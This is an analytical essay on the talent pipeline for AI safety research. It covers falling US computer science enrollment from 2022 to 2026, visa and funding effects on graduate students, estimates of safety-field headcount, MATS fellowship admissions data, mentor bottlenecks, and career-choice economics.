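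People who join a boom can also end up earning less. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2021) used French records that link workers to their employers. During the late 1990s, a third of skilled people entering the job market went into information and communication technology. They started on 5% higher pay than similar people in other sectors, but 15 years later they earned 6% less. If the difference changed at a steady rate, they fell behind after about seven years.

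In a revised version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), Hombert and Matray conclude that the skills of people who joined technology companies during the boom became obsolete unusually quickly. They reject the two most obvious explanations, that the companies hired weaker people or that the crash interrupted workers' careers. Investors had put disproportionately large sums into the companies whose workers later lost the most productivity. On a personal web page, Hombert says the loss of pay was concentrated in companies that attracted a lot of capital during the bubble.

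These results cover only private-sector employees, according to an *Execution Report* by cascad, which certifies that research results can be reproduced. The comparison would therefore exclude anyone who left for a public university or a government laboratory. France's job market may also reward experience differently from America's.

The French results suggest that people who joined capabilities teams at the height of a boom may eventually have less pay to give up by moving to safety. But if their pay has fallen because their skills are out of date, they may also be less useful to safety employers. Safety researchers could face the same kind of loss if they specialize in testing or controlling one generation of models.

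### What carries over to AI safety

A slump may raise the average quality of candidates for safety jobs. Employers would then get better recruits without having to identify the best among many unfamiliar applicants, as they must in an enrollment boom.

Whether a downturn would raise the average ability of safety researchers depends on who chooses the field in normal times. Teaching in the United States tends to attract graduates with lower test scores, partly because ability raises pay less in teaching than in business, so a recession can raise the average. Government evaluators may be in a similar position, since the UK AI Security Institute pays much less than a frontier lab. But some very able people already choose safety research because they think it matters. If they are a large part of the field, people who come only because of a slump could lower the average.

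Safety work is also harder to enter than teaching. Any college graduate could start teaching in Florida, at least temporarily, by passing one exam, but most safety jobs require research or engineering experience. The first people to move into safety in a slump would therefore probably be engineers and researchers who had lost jobs on capabilities teams or expected to lose them.

The largest difference is that schools and doctoral programs kept taking people during recessions, while safety employers may not, since their money comes from donors, governments and AI companies. Suppose a slump made each entrant 17% more productive, as in Boehm and Watzinger's study of economists. Safety research would still lose output if the number of places fell by more than about 15%. If places fell from 80 to 40, for example, the 40 entrants would produce about as much as 47 in a normal year.

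Some of the people who came because of the slump would later leave. The economists who applied for doctorates in a downturn were less likely to stay in academia. Among Florida teachers who started during the study years and later quit, those who had entered in a recession were better teachers than the rest, so schools lost part of what they had gained. The number of qualified applicants to Teach For America, which places talented graduates in schools, fell markedly as the economy recovered after 2009. People who left AI safety during a recovery could take what they had learned to capabilities teams, but safety employers would have to replace them when hiring was hardest.

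Most fellowships are also too short for people to wait out a downturn, as they could during a six-year economics doctorate. Someone who finishes a fellowship during a slump may have to look for a first job in the kind of weak market that did lasting harm to the economists Oyer studied.

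## AI and the fall in computer science enrollment, 2022 to 2026

Excitement about the personal computer and the web helped fill American computer science courses in earlier booms. Excitement about AI seemed to do the same at first, as enrollment kept growing for almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Enrollment then fell sharply, although interest in AI had not faded. This time, the technology could do some of the work that students were training for.

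### How far enrollment has fallen

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from most American colleges, reports separate figures for computer science and for a much broader group of subjects. Its computer science count, which covers students in four-year degrees, rose 56% from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11% to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

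The broad group, computer and information sciences, also includes subjects such as information technology. It had about 606,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges in fall 2025, down 8.1% in a year, and about 190,000 graduate students, down 14.0%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that the group shrank again in fall 2026, losing 12.4% of its undergraduates at four-year colleges, 12.3% of its students at two-year colleges and 10.4% of its graduate students. Undergraduate enrollment in all subjects grew by 0.6%.

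The 2026 figures could still change because only about 46% of institutions had sent in data (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). However, the preliminary fall of 15% that Higher Ed Dive reported for graduate students the previous year was close to the final figure of 14.0%.

Over the two years combined, computer science enrollment fell by almost 20% among undergraduates at four-year colleges and 23% among graduate students. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), also using Clearinghouse data, gave two-year losses of 18% for undergraduates and 27% for graduate students. The 27% is probably too high for the country as a whole, because it implies that the colleges in the preliminary data lost more than 18% of their computer science graduate students in the first year, compared with 14.0%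 in the final national count.

Most degree counts were still rising in 2025. The Computing Research Association found that doctorate-granting departments took in 12.9% fewer new computer science undergraduates in 2025 than in 2024, yet awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees, 12.8% more than the year before. Stanford may have turned earlier than most. It awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026, a fall of almost 14%, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

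### How much of the fall is relabeling

Some students who would once have majored in computer science now study similar material under another name. Data science and data analytics, which the federal government added to its list of college subjects in 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025. Both are listed outside computer and information sciences, so a student who chooses data science instead of computer science lowers enrollment in that category. The category includes AI degrees, so their growth cannot explain its decline unless colleges classify them elsewhere.

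Relabeling probably explains only a minority of the fall. The National Student Clearinghouse percentages imply that the broad group lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges and 31,000 graduate students in the year to fall 2025, a total of 84,000. To offset that loss, data science would have had to grow from almost nothing to 80,000 students in one year. If it grew by 30%, for example, it gained about 18,000 students, just over a fifth of the loss, and some of them would never have chosen computer science.

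More students may have switched to engineering. National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026) counted about 41,000 more engineering students at four-year colleges than a year earlier. That increase equals roughly three quarters of the undergraduates that computer and information sciences had lost by the previous fall. Enrollment totals cannot show how many of these engineering students would otherwise have studied computer science. But an engineer with good mathematics and some machine learning courses could be as useful to a safety employer as a computer science graduate, so the pool of potential recruits has probably shrunk less than the number of computer science majors.

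More students in other subjects are also taking individual AI courses. The University of Florida offers more than 200, which enroll 14,000 students a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (2026). Northwestern's computer science department doubled its staff during the boom and now teaches more students from outside the major. It is simplifying the entry requirements for its AI classes and trying to hire three more professors, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). One or two courses will not prepare many people for technical research, but they could help a lawyer or psychologist who wants an oversight role.

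### Why undergraduates turned away

Admission limits caused much of the mid-1980s decline in computer science enrollment, and they may have contributed to the recent one on a few campuses. At the University of Michigan, declared computer science majors rose from 748 in fall 2013 to 2,503 in fall 2023. Nearly 1,200 undergraduates took one required course in the winter of 2024. An instructional aide told MarketWatch about having to leave confused students after five minutes because a hundred others were waiting. Enrollment has since fallen 48%. The university had acted to relieve the strain, so its own decisions may explain some of that fall.

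At Berkeley, limited capacity is more likely than weak demand to explain the fall in computer science enrollment. Since 2023 the university has chosen most of its computer science majors through competitive applications, so the size of the major depends largely on how many students it is willing to teach.

Such limits cannot explain the national fall. Two-year colleges generally accept all applicants, yet they lost about the same share of their students as four-year colleges did in fall 2026. Many departments also have room for more students. Faculty at several institutions told MarketWatch (2026) that they had rushed to hire around 2023 and now had too many instructors. Williams College, which used to drop large numbers of students from its introductory courses, no longer has to. The University of Tennessee lost 17% of its computer science undergraduates in 2025, and Carleton College has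 73 senior majors but only 34 junior majors.

Visa restrictions were not the main cause of the fall in undergraduate computer science enrollment. International undergraduate enrollment in all subjects rose 3.2% in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), while undergraduate enrollment in computer and information sciences fell 8.1% at four-year colleges. International undergraduate enrollment fell in 2026, but only by 3%.

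The most likely causes are weak hiring and fear that AI will replace programmers. ABC News reported that enrollment fell as job postings for software developers dropped and AI agents took over more entry-level work. Mehran Sahami, chair of Stanford's computer science department, cited large layoffs at technology companies and a perception that AI would write more of the code. Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior research director, told KQED that AI had influenced the shift. Growth in engineering and health courses supports this explanation by suggesting that students were avoiding software, not college or technical subjects in general.

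None of this evidence separates the effect of fear of automation from that of weak hiring. Both would reduce enrollment in the same subject at about the same time, and students who see few openings may blame AI even if it isn't the cause. If students are responding mainly to current hiring, as in the cobweb model, they should return when jobs do, though perhaps after several years, as happened after the dot-com crash. If they expect AI to keep taking over programming, a hiring recovery might not bring them back. Telling which matters more would require a period in which hiring recovered while AI kept improving.

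Aaron Reed, who heads Neumont University in Salt Lake City, expects falling enrollment and renewed demand to eventually create a shortage of graduates, a pattern similar to a cobweb cycle. Reed has an interest in telling students this. Neumont renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and dropped "Computer Science" from its name in 2025.

Students already studying computer science were also less likely to stay in college. Only 85.0% of bachelor's students in the field who started in fall 2024 returned the next fall, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). That rate was down 1.3 percentage points in two years and was the lowest among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering.

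### Master's students and visas

The fall in master's enrollment has a different cause. The best figures by visa status come from *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), a report by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics center. They cover all of science, engineering and health. The table adds details from Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 周's *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (2026). I calculated the rounded figures from the published percentages.

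| New full-time students | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's, temporary visa | 78,309 | 61,263 | 41,360 |
| Master's, US citizen or permanent resident | 75,236 | 81,016 | about 86,700 |
| Doctoral, temporary visa | 23,204 | 23,756 | 19,915 |
| Doctoral, US citizen or permanent resident | 27,049 | about 27,600 | 26,349 |

The number of new master's students from abroad fell by 47% in two years, while the number from the United States rose by about 15%. Computer science is especially exposed to a drop in foreign students because 62.6% of its new master's students in 2025 came from outside North America, according to the Computing Research Association. Total enrollment in computer science master's programs across a fixed group of 91 departments fell by 26.2% in a single year, from 35,735 to 26,367.

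The Computing Research Association attributes the 26.2% drop in total enrollment mainly to tighter visa policy, not to less interest among Americans. That is plausible, but new enrollment fell by only 10.3%, so part of the drop must have come from large earlier classes finishing their degrees.

The decline in international students also began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The number of new master's students on temporary visas had already fallen 22% in 2024. The Council of Graduate Schools (CGS 2025) found a similar fall in new international graduate students that year and thought mathematics and computer science had probably contributed to it. Weak hiring in the technology industry may be one reason, since many international students hope to work in the United States after graduating.

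Policy has probably mattered more since then. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports a survey of about 800 colleges, in which international graduate enrollment fell another 15% that fall. Asked what caused the overall international decline, 88% of colleges named the visa application process, 70% named travel restrictions and 45% named costs. These are administrators' opinions, but administrators see which admitted students don't arrive.

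Caps on federal loans for graduate students, which took effect in 2026, may be a new obstacle for American master's students. Master's enrollment across all subjects dropped by 3.7% that fall, but Holsapple told Palmer and Knott that the data could not yet show whether the caps had any effect.

### Doctoral students and research money

Excitement about AI does seem to have attracted applicants at the doctoral level. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of 63 departments, doctoral applications from abroad rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. Yet the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446. Applicants often apply to several universities, so the number of people applying may have grown more slowly than the number of applications, but a lack of interest cannot easily explain the fall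 in new students.

Universities may have offered fewer doctoral places because they were unsure of their research funding. They usually promise doctoral students several years of support, much of it from federal grants. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by about 55% for 2027. The agency's 2026 budget fell by only 0.9%, but departments have to decide how many students they can support before they know what Congress will approve. The National Institutes of Health had also terminated 1,392 grants by April 2026, as 周 reported, though it later restored some. Most of those grants probably had little to do with computer science, so uncertainty about future budgets is more relevant here.

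Visas also affect doctoral enrollment. Across science, engineering and health, international students accounted for about three quarters of the fall in new doctoral students in 2025. But the number of new American students fell too, by 4.4%, which visa policy cannot explain.

The decline continued into 2026. The Association of American Universities surveyed 55 major research universities and found that they had admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for the fall than a year earlier. Applications from American students rose 3%, while those from abroad fell 21%, according to survey data quoted in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026). These figures cover all subjects, but if they apply to computer science too, universities are now short of both places and foreign applicants in the field.

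A new federal rule could make doctorates harder for international students to finish. It would limit their stay to four years, less time than most doctorates take, unless the government approves a longer one. A judge has temporarily blocked the rule, according to *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed charging universities $70,000 for each international student who uses the program that lets graduates work temporarily in the United States. Participation in that program fell 6% in fall 2026, before the proposal took effect. The fee would make it harder for foreign graduates to take a first job at an American safety organization.

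### Why the graduate decline matters more for research

Doctoral students learn to choose a question and test it, and many of the people who will later supervise newcomers are now doctoral students. A small fall in their number can therefore harm safety research as much as a far larger fall in the number of undergraduates.

Suppose that 2% of people with bachelor's degrees and 40% of people with doctorates have the skills safety research needs. The 15% fall in the Computing Research Association's group amounts to about 255 fewer new doctoral students. If all of them would have finished, the field loses about 102 people with those skills, as many as it would lose from 5,100 fewer bachelor's graduates. The percentages are invented, but losing a given number of doctoral graduates removes far more potential safety researchers than losing the same number of bachelor's graduates, as long as the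 skills are much more common among people with doctorates.

The much larger fall in master's students probably matters less than its size suggests, because many master's programs consist mainly of classes. The field still loses engineers and some future doctoral students. Some people who don't get a doctoral place might learn research through a fellowship instead.

Doctoral programs could partly make up for the lost places by being more selective, unless visa problems keep out some of the strongest applicants. The surplus of instructors for introductory courses cannot replace the grants that pay for doctoral students.

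### When the smaller classes finish

The table adds the usual completion lag for each degree to the year students started.

| Started in fall | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2027 | 2024–2025 | 2028–2029 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2025–2026 | 2029–2030 |
| 2025 | 2029 | 2026–2027 | 2030–2031 |
| 2026 | 2030 | 2027–2028 | 2031–2032 |

Students who started a bachelor's degree at the fall 2024 peak graduate in 2028, and the smaller entering class of 2026 graduates in 2030. But the record graduating class could come in 2026 or 2027 if degrees again peak two to three years after total enrollment does. Some students who started in 2024 have left the subject or dropped out.

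Master's graduates should become scarcer first, because their programs are short. The Computing Research Association expects the number of computer science master's degrees to fall within a year or two of 2025.

New PhDs will remain plentiful for longer. Departments in the fixed group awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025 and had a record 10,056 doctoral students. The Computing Research Association expects the fall in admissions to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s. If computer science admissions fell 15% in 2026, as they did in other subjects, and new enrollment fell by the same percentage, the group took in about 1,230 new doctoral students that year, 28% fewer than in 2024. Most would finish in 2031 or 2032, shortly after the smaller undergraduate class that entered in 2026 graduates.

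## How the safety field took in newcomers, 2021 to 2026

The number of safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but the AI enrollment boom can't have caused much of that growth. Students who started a bachelor's degree after ChatGPT appeared won't graduate until 2027. Publicity about AI seems to have had a faster effect, by drawing applications for safety work from people who already had most of the skills they needed. Within a few years the field had far more applicants than it could train.

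### Counts of safety researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were in technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the estimated total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical organizations and 45 non-technical ones, then guessed how many people worked on safety at each by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses for active technical organizations added up to 620 people, or 604 after later corrections.

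The growth rate is less certain than the doubling suggests. McAleese fitted a curve to the technical list and got 21% a year, but used each organization's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010 onward. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The two headline counts imply 26% a year, but the 2022 count left out some organizations that already existed. The organizations on the 2025 list that were active in 2022 add up to about 400 FTEs, rather than 300. If none of them had grown since, the field grew by only 15% a year.

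New employers account for much of the increase. About 240 of the 620 people worked at organizations that started in 2023 or later, including 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

The count mostly misses people outside organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that this leaves out a lot of academic work, and McAleese agreed. McAleese had suspected in an earlier discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety research was growing faster in universities than in new nonprofits. There is also some overcounting, though probably less than undercounting. The list includes 25 people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter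 of its work was relevant.

In a newer Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the safety staff at only the leading companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, the total was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese listed only 85 technical safety researchers at the first three and none at xAI. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from 620 to about 900. However, Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear and might include policy staff or content moderators.

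Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the whole field for 2026. Zurek looked for one that spring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had written about hiring, and did not find one.

Even allowing for the omissions, safety's share of AI research has probably fallen, although the number of safety researchers doubled. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or about 41% a year, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. As in the earlier example with 80 places, the share can fall without any loss of interest in safety.

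### From 2,203 applicants to 108 fellows

MATS, one of the largest fellowships, has published unusually detailed admissions records. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale program, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors. MATS accepted 33% of applicants that summer, so about 94 people applied, or more if some declined their offers. By summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who started an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

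The table combines figures for summer 2026 from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) and MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026).

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
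| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted it | 108 | 4.9% |

About 600 people reached the last stage according to MATS's description of the process, but 1,059 did according to the matching analysis. The lower figure is close to the 638 on the track for experimental research. The number of offers is the same whichever figure is right.

The biggest cut came before any mentor had looked at an application. A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then graded the rest against written criteria. About three quarters of applicants chose the experimental track, which used this formula:

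**score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills**

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it came from a neighboring area, and by 0.6 if it came from a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with excellent research skills could therefore lose up to 20 points out of 100.

At MATS, 63 people went on the waiting list even though a mentor had considered them good enough to rank. That is about one for every two people who received an offer, so places seem to have run out before suitable candidates did.

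The growth in applications overstates the number of new people, though. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. In years when fewer newcomers apply, returning applicants can make up a small part of the shortfall.

The acceptance rate did not keep falling in 2026, although the 5.7% figure counts offers and may not be strictly comparable with earlier figures. MATS was also adding places. It ran its first autumn program that year, part of a move to three a year that MATS (2026) said would expand its capacity.

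People in the field disagree about whether tougher selection produced better fellows. MATS staff pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. A critic who hires in the field thought the typical fellow had become weaker over several programs, and that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Both could be right, because more mentors now look mainly for people who can run machine learning experiments and expect them to learn about strategy later.

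At a recent MATS poster session, one mentor thought that few projects were even attempting deep scientific work. This resembles the move from interpretation to calculation in Cold War physics courses, but crowding is a less likely cause at MATS, which has almost as many mentors as fellows. Three months is short for deep research, and a finished project helps a fellow's career more than a summer spent thinking.

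### Fellows and new jobs

Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, but gave no source for the estimate. Individual programs' published figures add up to much less. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 places, and the *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI policy research center, reports that a record 74 people joined its full-time fellowships. SPAR, which is remote and allows part-time work, accepted about 300 people in one round. The total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes part-time programs.

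By McAleese's counts, the field added about 230 jobs a year between 2022 and 2025, including non-technical ones. If it kept growing at that pace in 2026, nine to eleven people finished a fellowship for each new job.

That ratio makes the competition look worse than it is. Employers also hire to replace people who leave, McAleese's count misses many jobs, and some people complete more than one fellowship or return to a degree afterward. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 have found work in the field. But many of them looked for jobs when there were far fewer fellows, and MATS is more selective than most programs.

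### Whether supervisors are the bottleneck

Many people in the field blame a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers. The best evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025. Employers who could not spare time to train anyone wanted people who could choose their own research questions and contribute immediately. That excludes most people straight out of a fellowship, however able they are. Zurek reports that research by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also found a greater need for senior people.

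The interviews are limited evidence. MATS chose the organizations itself and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in how people describe the shortage.

Automation may be making it harder to start as a junior. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI agents because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Senior researchers can increasingly choose whether to spend a spare hour guiding a junior colleague or several agents.

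If many of them choose the agents, the shortage of supervisors could get worse, because today's juniors would be the supervisors in five years. Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. But the organizations were still mainly hiring people to run experiments on existing lines of research.

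MATS's selection of mentors is the strongest evidence against a general shortage of them. It accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 program. Its number of mentors also grew faster than its number of fellows, from seven for 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 100 for 120 fellows in summer 2026. If it accepted the same share that summer, about 370 people offered to mentor. That would be more than half of the technical researchers McAleese counted, so either the field is much larger than the count or many of the people who offered were not very senior.

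So enough people are willing to mentor, though too few may do it well. Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than employing one, because it ends after a few months and MATS pays the stipend. An employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years and pay their salary.

According to research that Zurek had not yet published, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A few governance fellowships have also left places empty. A shortage of mentors can't explain unfilled places. Either too few applicants meet a program's standard or the staff can't tell which ones do. Programs that receive thousands of applications have little time for each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some of the people they reject are probably good enough. According to the MATS interviews, some larger organizations were limited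 by a headcount rule.

Money has probably not been the main limit on fellowships. A place in MATS's winter 2027 program comes with a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks and a computing budget of up to $24,000, or $48,000 on technical tracks, according to MATS (2026). Even at the maximum of $67,200 each, 120 fellows would cost about $8 million before housing, travel and staff. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that one team at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into the field and support them. However, Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants, and that they pass up promising opportunities for lack of time.

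On this evidence, a lack of supervisors limits junior jobs, especially at small organizations, more than it limits fellowships. Programs have added training places faster than employers have added jobs.

### The reproduction number

University science has had a similar imbalance for decades. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2014), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, treated professors as a population that reproduces by training doctoral students. They borrowed a measure from the study of epidemics, the reproduction number, which is the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. For professors it is:

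**reproduction number = new doctorates per professor per year × years in a professor's career**

A professor of engineering in the United States trains an estimated 7.8 PhD graduates over a career. If the number of professors stays constant, each one leaves only one vacancy, so only about 13% of those graduates can become professors in the country.

More of them can while universities are growing:

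**share who can become professors ≈ (1 + yearly growth × years in a career) ÷ reproduction number**

If a career lasts 30 years and the number of posts grows by 3% a year, the share is 1.9 ÷ 7.8, or about 24%. If growth stops, the share immediately falls to 13%, even though professors train as many students as before.

A high reproduction number does little harm if graduates have good alternatives, as most engineers do. It is a bigger problem when the training prepares people mainly for research posts.

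### The biomedical glut

Biomedical research had that problem after 2003. Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Professors used much of the new money to hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do most of the daily laboratory work. The budget then stopped growing and lost value to inflation.

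The success rate for NIH research project grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Laboratories that had expanded needed more grants just to keep their staff. Many who had trained during the doubling of the NIH budget found few permanent research posts and stayed in temporary ones, as physicists had around 1970.

Multi-year grants made the change more abrupt. Suppose a funder spends $400 million a year on four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It makes 100 new grants a year, replacing the 100 that end. If its budget rises to $500 million, it can make 200 new grants that year. If the budget stays at $500 million the following year, only 100 old grants end, so the number of new grants falls by half, to 100.

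The doubling funded trainees much faster than it created permanent jobs for them. Professors had little reason to limit how many trainees they took on, because someone else would have to employ them later.

### Applying the arithmetic to fellowships

A safety mentor is in a similar position. Fellows help with the mentor's research while the program pays them, and the mentor does not have to find them jobs.

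Suppose that a mentor takes one fellow in two programs a year for ten years. That mentor has a reproduction number of 20, far higher than an engineering professor's. But most fellows want to be researchers, not mentors, so comparing them with all safety jobs is more useful:

**share of fellows who can get a safety job = jobs × (yearly growth + share of people who leave each year) ÷ fellows per year**

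The table assumes 2,250 fellows a year, the middle of Zurek's range. It also assumes that 10% of people leave the field each year, which is an invented figure. The second row covers the case where McAleese found only half the jobs.

| Jobs in the field | Jobs grow by 25% a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 385 openings, 17% of fellows | 110 openings, 5% of fellows |
| 2,200 | 770 openings, 34% of fellows | 220 openings, 10% of fellows |

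Even in the best case, about two thirds of fellows would have to do something else. That share could be somewhat lower if many fellows are part-time or attend several programs, but it would be higher if employers fill some openings with people who never did a fellowship. As in physics, most openings depend on growth.

A surplus of fellows should do less damage than the surplus of biomedical researchers did. A fellow who can't find a safety job has spent three months training rather than most of a decade, and usually has skills that other technology employers want. Programs can also shrink within months, whereas the supply of new doctorates takes years to adjust. The main harm may be that able people give up on the field after several rejections.

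Some fellows also create jobs by founding organizations, whereas a professor's students cannot found a university. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, paused a doctorate in machine learning, joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research. MATS (2026) counts 527 alumni and more than 30 initiatives they founded. If 30 of these employed ten people each on average, which is a guess, they would provide 300 jobs, or more than one for every two alumni. Funders would have to pay for most of those jobs, so alumni are likely to create fewer when money is short.

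### Career changers and consultants

Safety employers have relied heavily on universities to find new people. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. The most common answer was a university group, which 25% put in their top four, followed by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, at 20%. The team found respondents partly through organizations it funded, which probably inflated these figures. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. The results suggest that good student groups may have mattered more than the size of computer science courses.

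Experienced professionals have nothing comparable. Successif, High Impact Professionals and a few other organizations advise those who want to change careers, but Zurek thinks none reaches large numbers of them. Experienced professionals are the most likely to ease the shortage of supervisors, and their number does not depend on how many students enroll this year.

Some people do move into AI safety from other fields. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer and an investigative journalist with ten years' experience who had studied theoretical physics, both doing technical safety research. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow who had spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience, although its 2026 scoring formula disadvantaged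 people from distant fields.

A larger source might be people who work on safety without changing employers. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) asked whether consulting firms could supply them. They identified 403 firms that offered machine learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. Using LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of those employees could do machine learning research, with an 80% chance that the true number lay between 252 and 3,165. The middle estimate is almost twice McAleese's count of technical safety researchers.

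The range is wide because such people are very rare. When Schons and colleagues tested their method on 585 profiles that people had already assessed, it correctly classified 79% of the qualified people and 92.6% of the others. At that error rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 people in a pool of 3.27 million employees. Their statistical model corrects for such mistakes, but its estimates then depend heavily on assumptions about how common researchers are in each firm. With assumptions meant for consultancies, the model's estimate was only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees.

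The practical test is more convincing, though small. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, including some outside the 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. They had to extend a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model so that the method worked in stages. Three firms scored above 90%, two did well enough for a conditional recommendation, and three fell short. Two AI agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 30% to 40% on the same task, but newer agents would probably do much better.

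Hiring consultants has some advantages over hiring graduates. They are available within weeks, and a contract can end without anyone losing a job. Two firms did the trial free, and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that would be $90,000 to $700,000 per person, which overlaps with METR's salary range.

Consultants would still need direction. Even the highly competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder," such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve, so the field would still have to find one. That person could probably direct more engineers than fellows, because experienced engineers need less help with the details.

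## Choosing between safety and capabilities jobs, 2022 to 2026

Many people qualified for technical safety research could also get capabilities jobs. How many choose safety depends on what each kind of employer offers. Pay is the easiest to compare, but people also care whether they believe in the work, which models and how much computing power they can use, how other researchers regard the employer, and how long the job will last.

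### How much pay biologists gave up to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) provided the classic evidence that researchers accept lower pay for work they value. Simple salary comparisons can hide this effect because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared offers that the same person received during one job search.

From June 1998 to June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Of the 107 who took part, 66 had more than one research offer, and they reported 166 offers in total. In outline, the main model was:

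**log of salary offered = scientist effect + θ × (1 if the job allows publishing, 0 if not) + other features of the job + error**

The scientist effect controls for whatever makes a person attractive to every employer, such as ability, so θ measures differences among the offers each person receives.

Without the scientist effect, employers that allowed publishing seemed to pay about 3% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the effect included, θ was −0.27, meaning these employers offered the same scientist about 24% less. A biologist offered $70,000 by a company that banned publishing could expect an offer of about $53,000 from one that allowed it.

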